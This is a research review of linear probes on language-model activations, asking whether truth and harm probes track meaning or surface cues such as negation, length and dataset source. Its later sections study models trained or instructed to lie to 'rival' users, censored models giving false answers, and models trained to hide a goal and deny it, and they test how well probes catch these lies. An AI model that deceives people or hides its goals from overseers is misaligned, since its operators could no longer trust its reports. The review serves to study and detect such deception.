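For some properties, probes beat word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.83 for classifying text as positive or negative, while a probing method had 0.97, because sentiment depends on combinations such as "not bad". For toxicity, where single words are more informative, TF-IDF alone reached 0.904. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes for the capabilities that a request requires, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-based classifiers. In *Detecting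 High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics also did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets.

So a probe can pass this test. On TruthfulQA and the usual collections of harmful prompts, the labels are much more predictable from the text alone.

### TruthfulQA with the question hidden

In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that it was possible to do well on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. That version offers one true answer among several false ones, many of which paraphrase one another. For a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", three of the four options mention drugs. The right answer is the odd one out, which mentions the loss of childhood innocence.

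A second trick is to eliminate any answer that would make another option true as well. Turner and Kurzeja worked through 256 questions and estimated that the two tricks together would get 79.6% right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. This estimate was theoretical and probably slightly too high. When they had a language model apply the tricks, it got about two-thirds of the questions right.

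Lin and colleagues replied with the binary-choice version, whose false answers they chose by hand to match the true ones in format and length where possible. They also argued that models had not significantly exploited the flaw. If the extra options had contained useful hints, capable models should have scored higher on the multiple-choice version, but nearly all scored higher on the binary one.

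Going from several options to two weakens that comparison, because it also raises the score for random guessing to 50%. Still, a model that relied entirely on the two tricks would have dropped from as much as 80% to 50%, and this did not happen. The evidence rules out heavy use of the tricks but not occasional use.

The flaw matters less for probes than for models given all the options together. Probes like those of Li and colleagues score one answer at a time, so they cannot compare the options to find the odd one out. Their scores can still depend on an answer's wording, and the binary version did not remove differences in wording.

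Namjoo and colleagues measured these differences using six features of the answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these six numbers, with no access to the question, classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly and had an AUROC of 0.715. Namjoo and colleagues split the data by question.

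Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and none of the false ones. Labeling an answer true only if it opens with a negation would be right about 59.5% of the time. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. Hedging adds very little once the other features are included.

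*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.731 for a logistic regression on TruthfulQA, and attributes it to a difference in writing style, in that true answers are longer and more hedged. In the same comparison, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another had an AUROC of 0.311, so it usually ranked the false answer higher. Reversing its scores would give 0.689, close to the AUROC of the six surface features.

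TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, and the right response to a misconception is often to deny it, so negation is not simply a flaw in how the answers were written. For example, "nothing in particular" is a true answer to the question of what happens when you break a mirror, and it is typical of the benchmark's true answers. Namjoo and colleagues also make this point. But a probe that has learned to favour denials would do well on TruthfulQA and be useless as a general test of truth, because denials are not especially likely to be true outside a collection of misconceptions.

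### How much of the probes' accuracy could be wording

The best attention-head probe of Li and colleagues reached 83.3%, well above the 68.9% from six crude features, but on a different version of the data. Aiersilan's linear probes, which were 80.0% to 82.5% accurate, are a closer comparison because that dataset also had one true and one false answer per question. The six features therefore achieve about three-fifths of those probes' improvement over guessing.

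This does not mean that three-fifths of the probes' success comes from wording, since a probe may use knowledge to classify the same answers correctly. The other two-fifths may not come from knowledge either, because six features capture little of a text and a richer text classifier would probably do better.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the true answer from the two options in the binary version of TruthfulQA without seeing the question. For benchmarks with no separate training set, they trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. The model picked correctly 83% of the time.

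This does not prove that scoring 83% on TruthfulQA requires no knowledge of the truth. The score is close to Li and colleagues' figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because choosing between two answers is easier than labelling one answer at a time. The closest figure for a probe is its AUROC, which was 0.90 to 0.92 for Aiersilan's probes. Also, many TruthfulQA answers repeat enough of the question to make sense on their own, so a language model that reads "water cannot be turned into wine" can use information about water and wine from its training. The 83% therefore reflects style and knowledge in unknown proportions, while the 68.9% reflects almost entirely style.

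Chandak and colleagues add that a model that could use such shortcuts does not necessarily use them when it also sees the question. This is more reassuring for testing models on TruthfulQA than for probing, because researchers fit a probe to the labels, and the fitting procedure will use whatever separates them.

The text alone is more predictive on HaluEval-QA, where Aiersilan's probes had AUROCs above 0.99 and the six text features of Namjoo and colleagues reach 0.973. False answers in this dataset average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so length alone separates most of them. Length probably also explains why a single number from the first layer did so well there. On FEVER, the six features do worse than on TruthfulQA, while Aiersilan's probes did as well or slightly better, at 0.92 to 0.96. FEVER therefore gives the best evidence of the three datasets that the probes detect something beyond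 these cues, although earlier work had found that its claims alone partly predict their labels, again mainly through negation.

### Removing the cues and reversing them

Namjoo and colleagues built a procedure for cleaning such datasets. It fits the six-feature classifier and gives each pair of answers the score

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|

Here β_f is the weight of feature f in the classifier, and Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and false answers in pair i on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair's true and false answers differ in the same direction as in the dataset as a whole. A pair gets a high score if, for example, its true answer has two negations and its false answer has none.

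The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is at or below a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pairs that would not push the AUROC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remain, and the six features have an AUROC of 0.528 on them. Namjoo and colleagues call this subset TruthfulQA-476.

The cleaned set has a different mix of topics from the full set. It keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. Most superstition pairs were probably removed because the true answer is so often that nothing will happen. The ranking of 14 language models on the cleaned set correlates at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. This is somewhat below the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size but within their range.

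To see whether the cues had misled classifiers, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs about misconceptions with the cues reversed. The false answer is longer and hedged, and opens with a negation, while the true answer is a short positive statement. A second language model and then the researchers checked the labels. The classifiers were logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine models, six of them ordinary language models, so they were linear probes, though they weren't called that. Each had to choose the true answer from a pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

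| Language model | Trained on all of TruthfulQA | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on TruthfulQA-476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% |

The Llama probe trained on the full benchmark chose the false answer almost three times out of four. It had evidently learned something about TruthfulQA's wording that overrode whatever it had learned about truth. Training on the cleaned pairs helped much more than training on the same number of random pairs, which did not help much, so the gain comes from removing the cues rather than from the size of the training set. The improvement over the full benchmark was statistically significant for the first three models in the table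 and two of the three text-embedding models, but for none of the three Qwen models.

Even after cleaning, the Llama probe stayed slightly below 50%. The six features may not cover every cue, and pairs worded to mislead are hard for any classifier. Chandak and colleagues also give reason to be careful about cleaned benchmarks. A model fine-tuned on the answer options alone scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset that other researchers made partly to remove such shortcuts.

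Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 ordinary factual pairs without any instruction to use or avoid the cues. On these pairs, the six language-model probes trained on the full benchmark were right 61% to 68% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the classifier that used only the six surface features. With so few pairs, most of those differences are within the margin of error. The probes did poorly, but they used small models and averaged the final layer over all tokens, whereas Aiersilan found the best layers for truthfulness nearer the middle. The experiment shows that a probe trained on TruthfulQA can depend heavily on wording, but better-designed probes might depend on it less.

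### Word counts and harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made the corresponding comparison for harmful prompts. They paired each of seven collections of harmful prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with collections of harmless ones such as Alpaca. They then trained probes on the last token's activation in the final layer and tested them on a held-out 20%. Accuracy was above 98% in every combination. (Their main probe was a support vector machine, another standard way of finding a boundary between two classes. Logistic regression gave similar results.)

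The text-only baseline was Naive Bayes, one of the oldest spam-filtering methods. It counts how often each word or run of two or three words occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new prompt to classify it. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations were above 95%. A probe with 98% or 99% accuracy on these datasets therefore shows very little about what the model represents.

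Accuracy by layer also suggests that the labels can be predicted from the text alone. On three models, probes trained on BeaverTailsEval (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) were already 94% to 98% accurate at the first layer, where the models have done hardly any processing.

The text predicts the label so well because harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different sources. AdvBench and Alpaca, for example, differ even in punctuation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, many of which contained only one class, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A classifier trained on features extracted from a model's activations correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. A probe with access to the same information could therefore predict the label without detecting malice.

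Wang and colleagues' probes did badly on data from new sources. They trained the probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Dolly is a collection of harmless instructions and questions. The ranges in the table cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training set | Held-out accuracy | Share of Dolly flagged (harmless) | Share of HarmBench flagged (harmful) | Share of AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
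|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes flagged at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and one flagged none. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Changing the threshold would be unlikely to fix this.

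The phrasing of the prompts may plausibly explain the results. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe trained on the two could do well by telling questions from instructions. It would then classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench and HarmBench as safe and flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly, which is roughly what happened.

### Harmless prompts in harmful phrasing

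Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing directly by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about how to make a bomb became one about how to make bread. A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as benign, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

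Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The share that the probes correctly classified as benign rose to between 83% and 100%. They conclude that the probes rely on "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of prompts in the harmful datasets.

The first half of this experiment is strong evidence that the probes respond to something besides harmful content, since they still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts after it was removed. Content may still have had an effect, because the probes flagged at least 98.6% of the original prompts. Some of the rewrites must also have been odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", and it is hard to say how a probe should classify the result.

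The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret. A language model from OpenAI wrote Alpaca, the benign training set in this test, so the probes may have classified GPT-4o's paraphrases as benign because they resembled Alpaca's prose. That would still be a surface cue, but not quite the one Wang and colleagues identify. The experiment would also be more conclusive if it included paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probes classified those as benign too, the recovery would only show that they give the benign label to anything GPT-4o has reworded.

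Individual words also cause false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words but are harmless. Such words could partly explain the 99% accuracy that He and colleagues reported, because their topic-matched prompts still differed in words such as "steal".

### The probe, the training data or the model

These failures may occur because linear probes are too simple, because the probes learn the wrong thing from their training data, or because the models don't represent harmfulness in the activations that the probes use.

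Wang and colleagues found little support for the first. On one model, a small neural network and a logistic regression trained on the same activations matched the support vector machine's 99.0% held-out accuracy, but all three fell to between about 23% and 30% on the harmless rewrites. The neural network recovered somewhat better after paraphrasing, with 90.2% against 82.7%. Using other layers did not solve the problem either. In the AdvBench test, middle-layer probes did better than last-layer probes in two of three models, but none caught even half of the harmful prompts.

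Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models had no labelled examples to teach them the patterns of each dataset, so they must have used something more general, though alarming words could still have helped. This does not establish where the information is, because a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked. When it simply reads a request, the last token's activation might not contain that judgement in a form that a linear probe can use.

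A better test is to train a probe on data in which the wording does not reveal the label. Tsatsos did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), using XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos divided the 450 prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two kinds of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts that use similar language. The probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. It therefore had to distinguish, for example, killing a process from killing a person without training on that kind of contrast.

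The best text-only classifier, which used fragments of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. One that used whole words had 0.679, and prompt length alone had 0.508. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four models and beat the text classifier in every group for every model. So the activations contain information about harmfulness that simple text statistics miss, and a linear probe can find it when the training data requires it. The models were also base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so it is less likely that the probes were only detecting an upcoming refusal.

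This suggests that the failures Wang and colleagues found were caused mainly by the training data. If phrasing predicts every label in that data, training does not penalize a probe for relying on it.

XSTest did not fix the problem completely. Tsatsos also applied the probes to OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, using 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. For the Llama model, the advantage over the text classifier was only 0.03, within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the benign ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing only on Alpaca would have missed the high false-alarm rate on benign prompts that sound harmful.

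Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since the benchmark's own moderation process assigned them and some prompts are surely debatable. The probes' scores also shifted between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, even though the probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones more often than not. Shifted scores may also explain some of the very low detection rates in *False Sense of Security*, but they can't fully explain why some probes flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

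### Comparing two harmless collections

Besides using a text classifier, researchers can test whether a probe responds to the source of a prompt by comparing the probe's scores on two harmless collections. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did this with an early-layer and a middle-layer probe on Vicuna-7B, an older open chatbot.

Only the early-layer probe separated those collections better than it separated harmful from benign prompts in JailbreakBench. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who ran the study, conclude that it is largely a topic detector. The probe blocked 21 of the 100 harmful prompts when they were stated plainly.

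The middle-layer probe was much better. It had an AUROC of 0.933 on JailbreakBench and blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful prompts. But it also separated the two harmless collections fairly well, so a probe can detect harm well and still respond strongly to where a prompt came from.

With its threshold set for 1% false alarms on general instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benign prompts in JailbreakBench and 15% of a harmless sample from OR-Bench. The early-layer probe blocked only 7% and 1% of the same prompts, respectively, but it missed four out of five harmful requests.

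## Truthfulness probes on new topics, wordings and situations

A probe that detects truth should work on statements unlike those it was trained on. Researchers test this by training a probe on one set of true and false statements, such as statements about cities, and scoring it on another, such as statements about chemical elements. If the probe works on both sets, it can't be relying only on cues peculiar to the first. If it fails on the second, either the activations for those statements don't contain the information that separates true from false, or the probe's direction misses it. Training a second probe on the new set helps to tell which, because if that probe succeeds, the activations do contain the information.

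### Statements containing "not"

An early dispute about transfer concerned negation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. The probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and used activations from late layers of LLaMA-30B. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on short statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. They then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges in the table cover three layers.

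| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

The probes did only slightly better than guessing, even after extra training on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic.

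A probe that ignored the word "not" would misjudge a negated statement whenever it had judged the original correctly, so it would be right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The probes' actual accuracy was higher, so "not" did affect their scores, but usually not enough to reverse them. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive statements but not elsewhere.

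Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that such a feature might be how closely two things are associated, as Paris and France are. A model could represent this as well as whether a statement is true.

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Italy | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | No |

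A probe trained only on the two positive statements can use either column. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for truth (1 or −1) and a larger one for association (3 or −3). The positive statements have activations (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 6). This direction gives "Paris is not in France" a score of 16 and "Paris is not in Italy" a score of −16, so the false statement scores higher than the true one. If the training data includes all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

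Marks and Tegmark tested this idea on three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and negated versions of some of them. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on non-negated statements about Spanish words, regardless of the fitting method. The number and Spanish statements have almost nothing in common except that some of each are true and some are false.

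The negated datasets also help to separate truth from likelihood. For positive statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability that the largest model gave the text was 0.95. For the negated versions it was −0.89, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after a phrase like "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected likely text would therefore do worse than chance on the negated statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict.

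These results are good evidence that the larger models represent something more general than association or likelihood, but they have two limitations that matter for TruthfulQA. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, so their probes could be detecting what people commonly believe, which TruthfulQA is designed to separate from truth. They also subtracted each dataset's average activation before scoring. This corrects for overall shifts in scores between datasets, but someone checking a single answer can't do it.

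Later work has largely settled the negation dispute. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that a direction learned only from positive statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Training on both positive and negated statements separates these two directions. Their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes directly on negated statements and found no loss of performance. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right that their probes had not learned truth, but the failure was in the probes and their training data, not in the model's activations.

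### The search for a universal direction

If adding negations helps, adding many more kinds of data might help further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 49 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A linear probe's hyperplane is the boundary between what it classifies as true and what it classifies as false, and a universal one would separate true from false on any task.

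They first trained probes for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on eight other datasets covering trivia and science questions, summaries of news articles, and sentence completion. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model on the same data and asked the original model whether each answer was correct.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on eight other datasets |
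|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The probes lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing. The fine-tuned model did little better, so the main problem was probably the TruthfulQA training data rather than the simplicity of a linear probe. This fits the evidence that wording helps to predict TruthfulQA's labels. But some of the drop may come from shifted scores, because Liu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and reported accuracy, not AUROC.

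Next they trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which belonged to three kinds of task absent from training. The probes combined the outputs of the attention heads that had best separated correct from incorrect answers in the training tasks. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the difference-of-means probe, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly and 60.9% for classifying answers by their probability. The difference-of-means probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-chat, though asking Llama-2-13B-chat directly was almost as accurate, at 72.7%.

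The variety of the training data mattered much more than the quantity. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, presumably because more examples of the same kind repeat the same accidental cues, while a new kind of task makes some of those cues useless.

Liu and colleagues describe the results as positive signs that a universal hyperplane exists. An accuracy of 70%, when guessing gives 50%, shows that some information carries over between quite different tasks, but it is less clear that this information is about truth. In the sentence-completion datasets, the correct answer is the ending that fits a story or situation, and a bad ending isn't a false statement. The shared direction may therefore represent something closer to "this answer fits the question".

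The results on XSum, a set of very short summaries of news articles, show that much of what a probe learns can be specific to one dataset. The logistic regression probe was 64% accurate on XSum when its training data contained no summaries. Adding a different summarization dataset raised this only to 66%, but adding examples from XSum itself raised it to 90%. The probe therefore learned little from the closely related task that helped on XSum. A GPT-4 model wrote false answers for many of the datasets, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize that model's errors in each dataset.

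### Unfamiliar wording

A probe might also fail because the model's representation of truth degrades when a statement looks unusual. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models and four datasets, including TruthfulQA. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to match the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe for each altered version, so a drop in performance could not come from applying an old probe to new text.

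They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to token uᵢ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. Performance also fell on the other datasets. For a non-linear probe, the standardized slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on science questions and −1.76 on MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects. Translation was an exception, because it reduced AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity.

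Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. Some of the alterations may instead have made the statements hard to read. A typo in a name or number can remove the fact the model needs to judge, and machine translation makes mistakes. The model's own true-or-false judgements got worse faster than the linear probe's, with slopes of −0.64 and −0.43, so the probes were not missing information that the model could still use when asked. Either way, a probe's score on clean statements is probably close to the best it can achieve.

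Using a larger model did not prevent the decline, which was steepest in the largest one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and gentlest in Gemma-3-4B. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transfer better in larger models, but they varied the topic and structure of error-free sentences, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The text before a statement also affects probe scores. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences before a statement. The probes generally responded to this context, but their scores often changed even when the added text should have made no difference to whether the statement was true.

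### Untrue answers and lies

Researchers have also tested whether probes trained on other data work on TruthfulQA. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They trained logistic regression probes on 306 pairs of short conversations. In each pair, the user told the model to be accurate in one conversation and to give false information in the other. The model gave the same answer in both, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal.

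| Model | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on deceptive role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.606 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.527 | 0.817 |

The probes were little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, even though Casademunt and colleagues had used it as one of three datasets for choosing the layer and the wording of the instructions. Much of this is due to the training data, where the answers within a pair did not differ in truth. The probes could therefore learn only whether the model had been instructed to deceive, and TruthfulQA contains no such instruction. The low scores don't show that the Qwen models lack a direction for truth. Testing for one would require training a probe on true and false statements in the same models.

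A probe may detect false statements without detecting lies, or the reverse. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false. The term excludes misconceptions that the model sincerely repeats, but includes true statements that it believes to be false.

Labels for lies therefore require evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds:

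- The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example through the result of a search that the model ran.
- The model gives a different answer when it has no incentive to lie.
- Training gave the model the belief, as with well-known facts or a hidden goal that researchers deliberately trained into it.

Casademunt and colleagues relied mainly on the second kind, since the censored models sometimes gave correct answers to the same questions. They applied their probes to the models' own answers on censored topics. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on truthful and untruthful answers, was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. The Qwen3-32B probe flagged 86% of untruthful answers but also 43% of truthful ones. The smaller model's probe flagged 69% of untruthful answers and 3% of truthful ones, although the margins of error suggest that there were only about 30 truthful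 answers. These results are much better than those on TruthfulQA, so a probe that is nearly useless on that benchmark may still detect some deceptive answers.

### How a truth probe can score below chance

Some truth probes do worse than chance when a model is deceiving. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, published in September 2026, Dylan Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374 from two other studies. He shows that such scores can arise even when a linear probe can recover the truth perfectly, so they don't prove that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

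The demonstration uses a game in which the model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other value. Each prompt assigns a letter to each value, and the letters change from trial to trial, so no letter always means 1.

| User | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
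| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In these conversations, the secret value and the required answer always match, so the probe could learn to detect either one and still be perfect on new conversations with allies. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the secret value, so a probe that detects the answer will rank the conversations in exactly the wrong order.

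The arithmetic is the same as for negation, with the required answer in place of association. If the answer affects the activation more than the secret value does, a direction trained on allies will mostly reflect the answer. The answer plausibly has the larger effect in the final layer, where the model is about to produce it.

An AUROC near 0 is also quite different from one near 0.5. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, reversing its scores gives 0.994. Even without the reversal, the probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, because the two labels are opposites on every rival trial. The two AUROCs therefore always add up to 1, so "very bad truth detector" and "very good answer detector" describe the same result.

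Jayabahu either used rewards to train models to play the game or instructed them to deceive rivals. The table gives the AUROC for the secret value, using final-layer activations from conversations with rivals.

| Model | Rival questions answered falsely | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
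| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, so about half of its answers were false by coincidence. Its probe did not score below chance. It is unclear what a probe trained only on honest answers will detect, but such a probe does not always detect the wrong thing.

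Training on both kinds of conversation solves the problem because the required answer then matches the secret value only about half the time, so the answer alone doesn't help predict it. Knowing whether the user is an ally or a rival doesn't help a linear probe either. The secret value equals the answer for an ally and the opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of the answer and the user's role can express that rule. For a linear probe to work, the activations must therefore contain the secret value, or something equivalent to it, separately from the answer and the role.

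The repaired probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe for Gemma-2-9B was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests that it detected the result of a calculation. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in that version. When Jayabahu applied a direction from the original game unchanged to the new one, AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Mixed training found a direction that worked across allies and rivals, but it did not find a universal truth direction.

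A probe can be perfectly accurate on honest answers and still have this problem. Jayabahu tested two probes on one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, the first trained on that wording and the second on a different one. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

The remedy requires examples in which the model is known to be deceptive, but a developer may have none if no one has yet caught the model lying.

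### Training on many kinds of lie

One way around this is to train on lies that anyone can identify from the conversation and hope that the probe also detects lies that depend on the model's private beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" In one group, the original answer may be honest or deceptive, and so may the reply to the follow-up question. "Yes" is therefore sometimes true and sometimes a lie, so the probe can't succeed by learning to recognize a particular reply.

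The researchers tested four kinds of probe. One averages the scores of linear probes from several layers, and the other three are non-linear. To score an answer, the researchers often added a follow-up question and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

On the 90 censored questions from Casademunt and colleagues, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This is far better than the earlier probes did. The larger and more varied training set is a likely reason, since the linear probe also did well. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used different models and kept only the answers that a judge considered clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which makes the task easier.

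They also say that a text-only monitor from a Chinese developer should fail on these questions, because it would share the censorship. But Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B classified its own answers with 86% balanced accuracy when asked to treat them as another model's, so it could recognize many of the falsehoods without a probe.

Lies about hidden goals are harder to detect from the text alone, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. Their most elaborate probe had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal some lies that a transcript cannot. The evidence that a probe is necessary is weaker, because the probability that the model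 itself gave to admitting the lie, when asked, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

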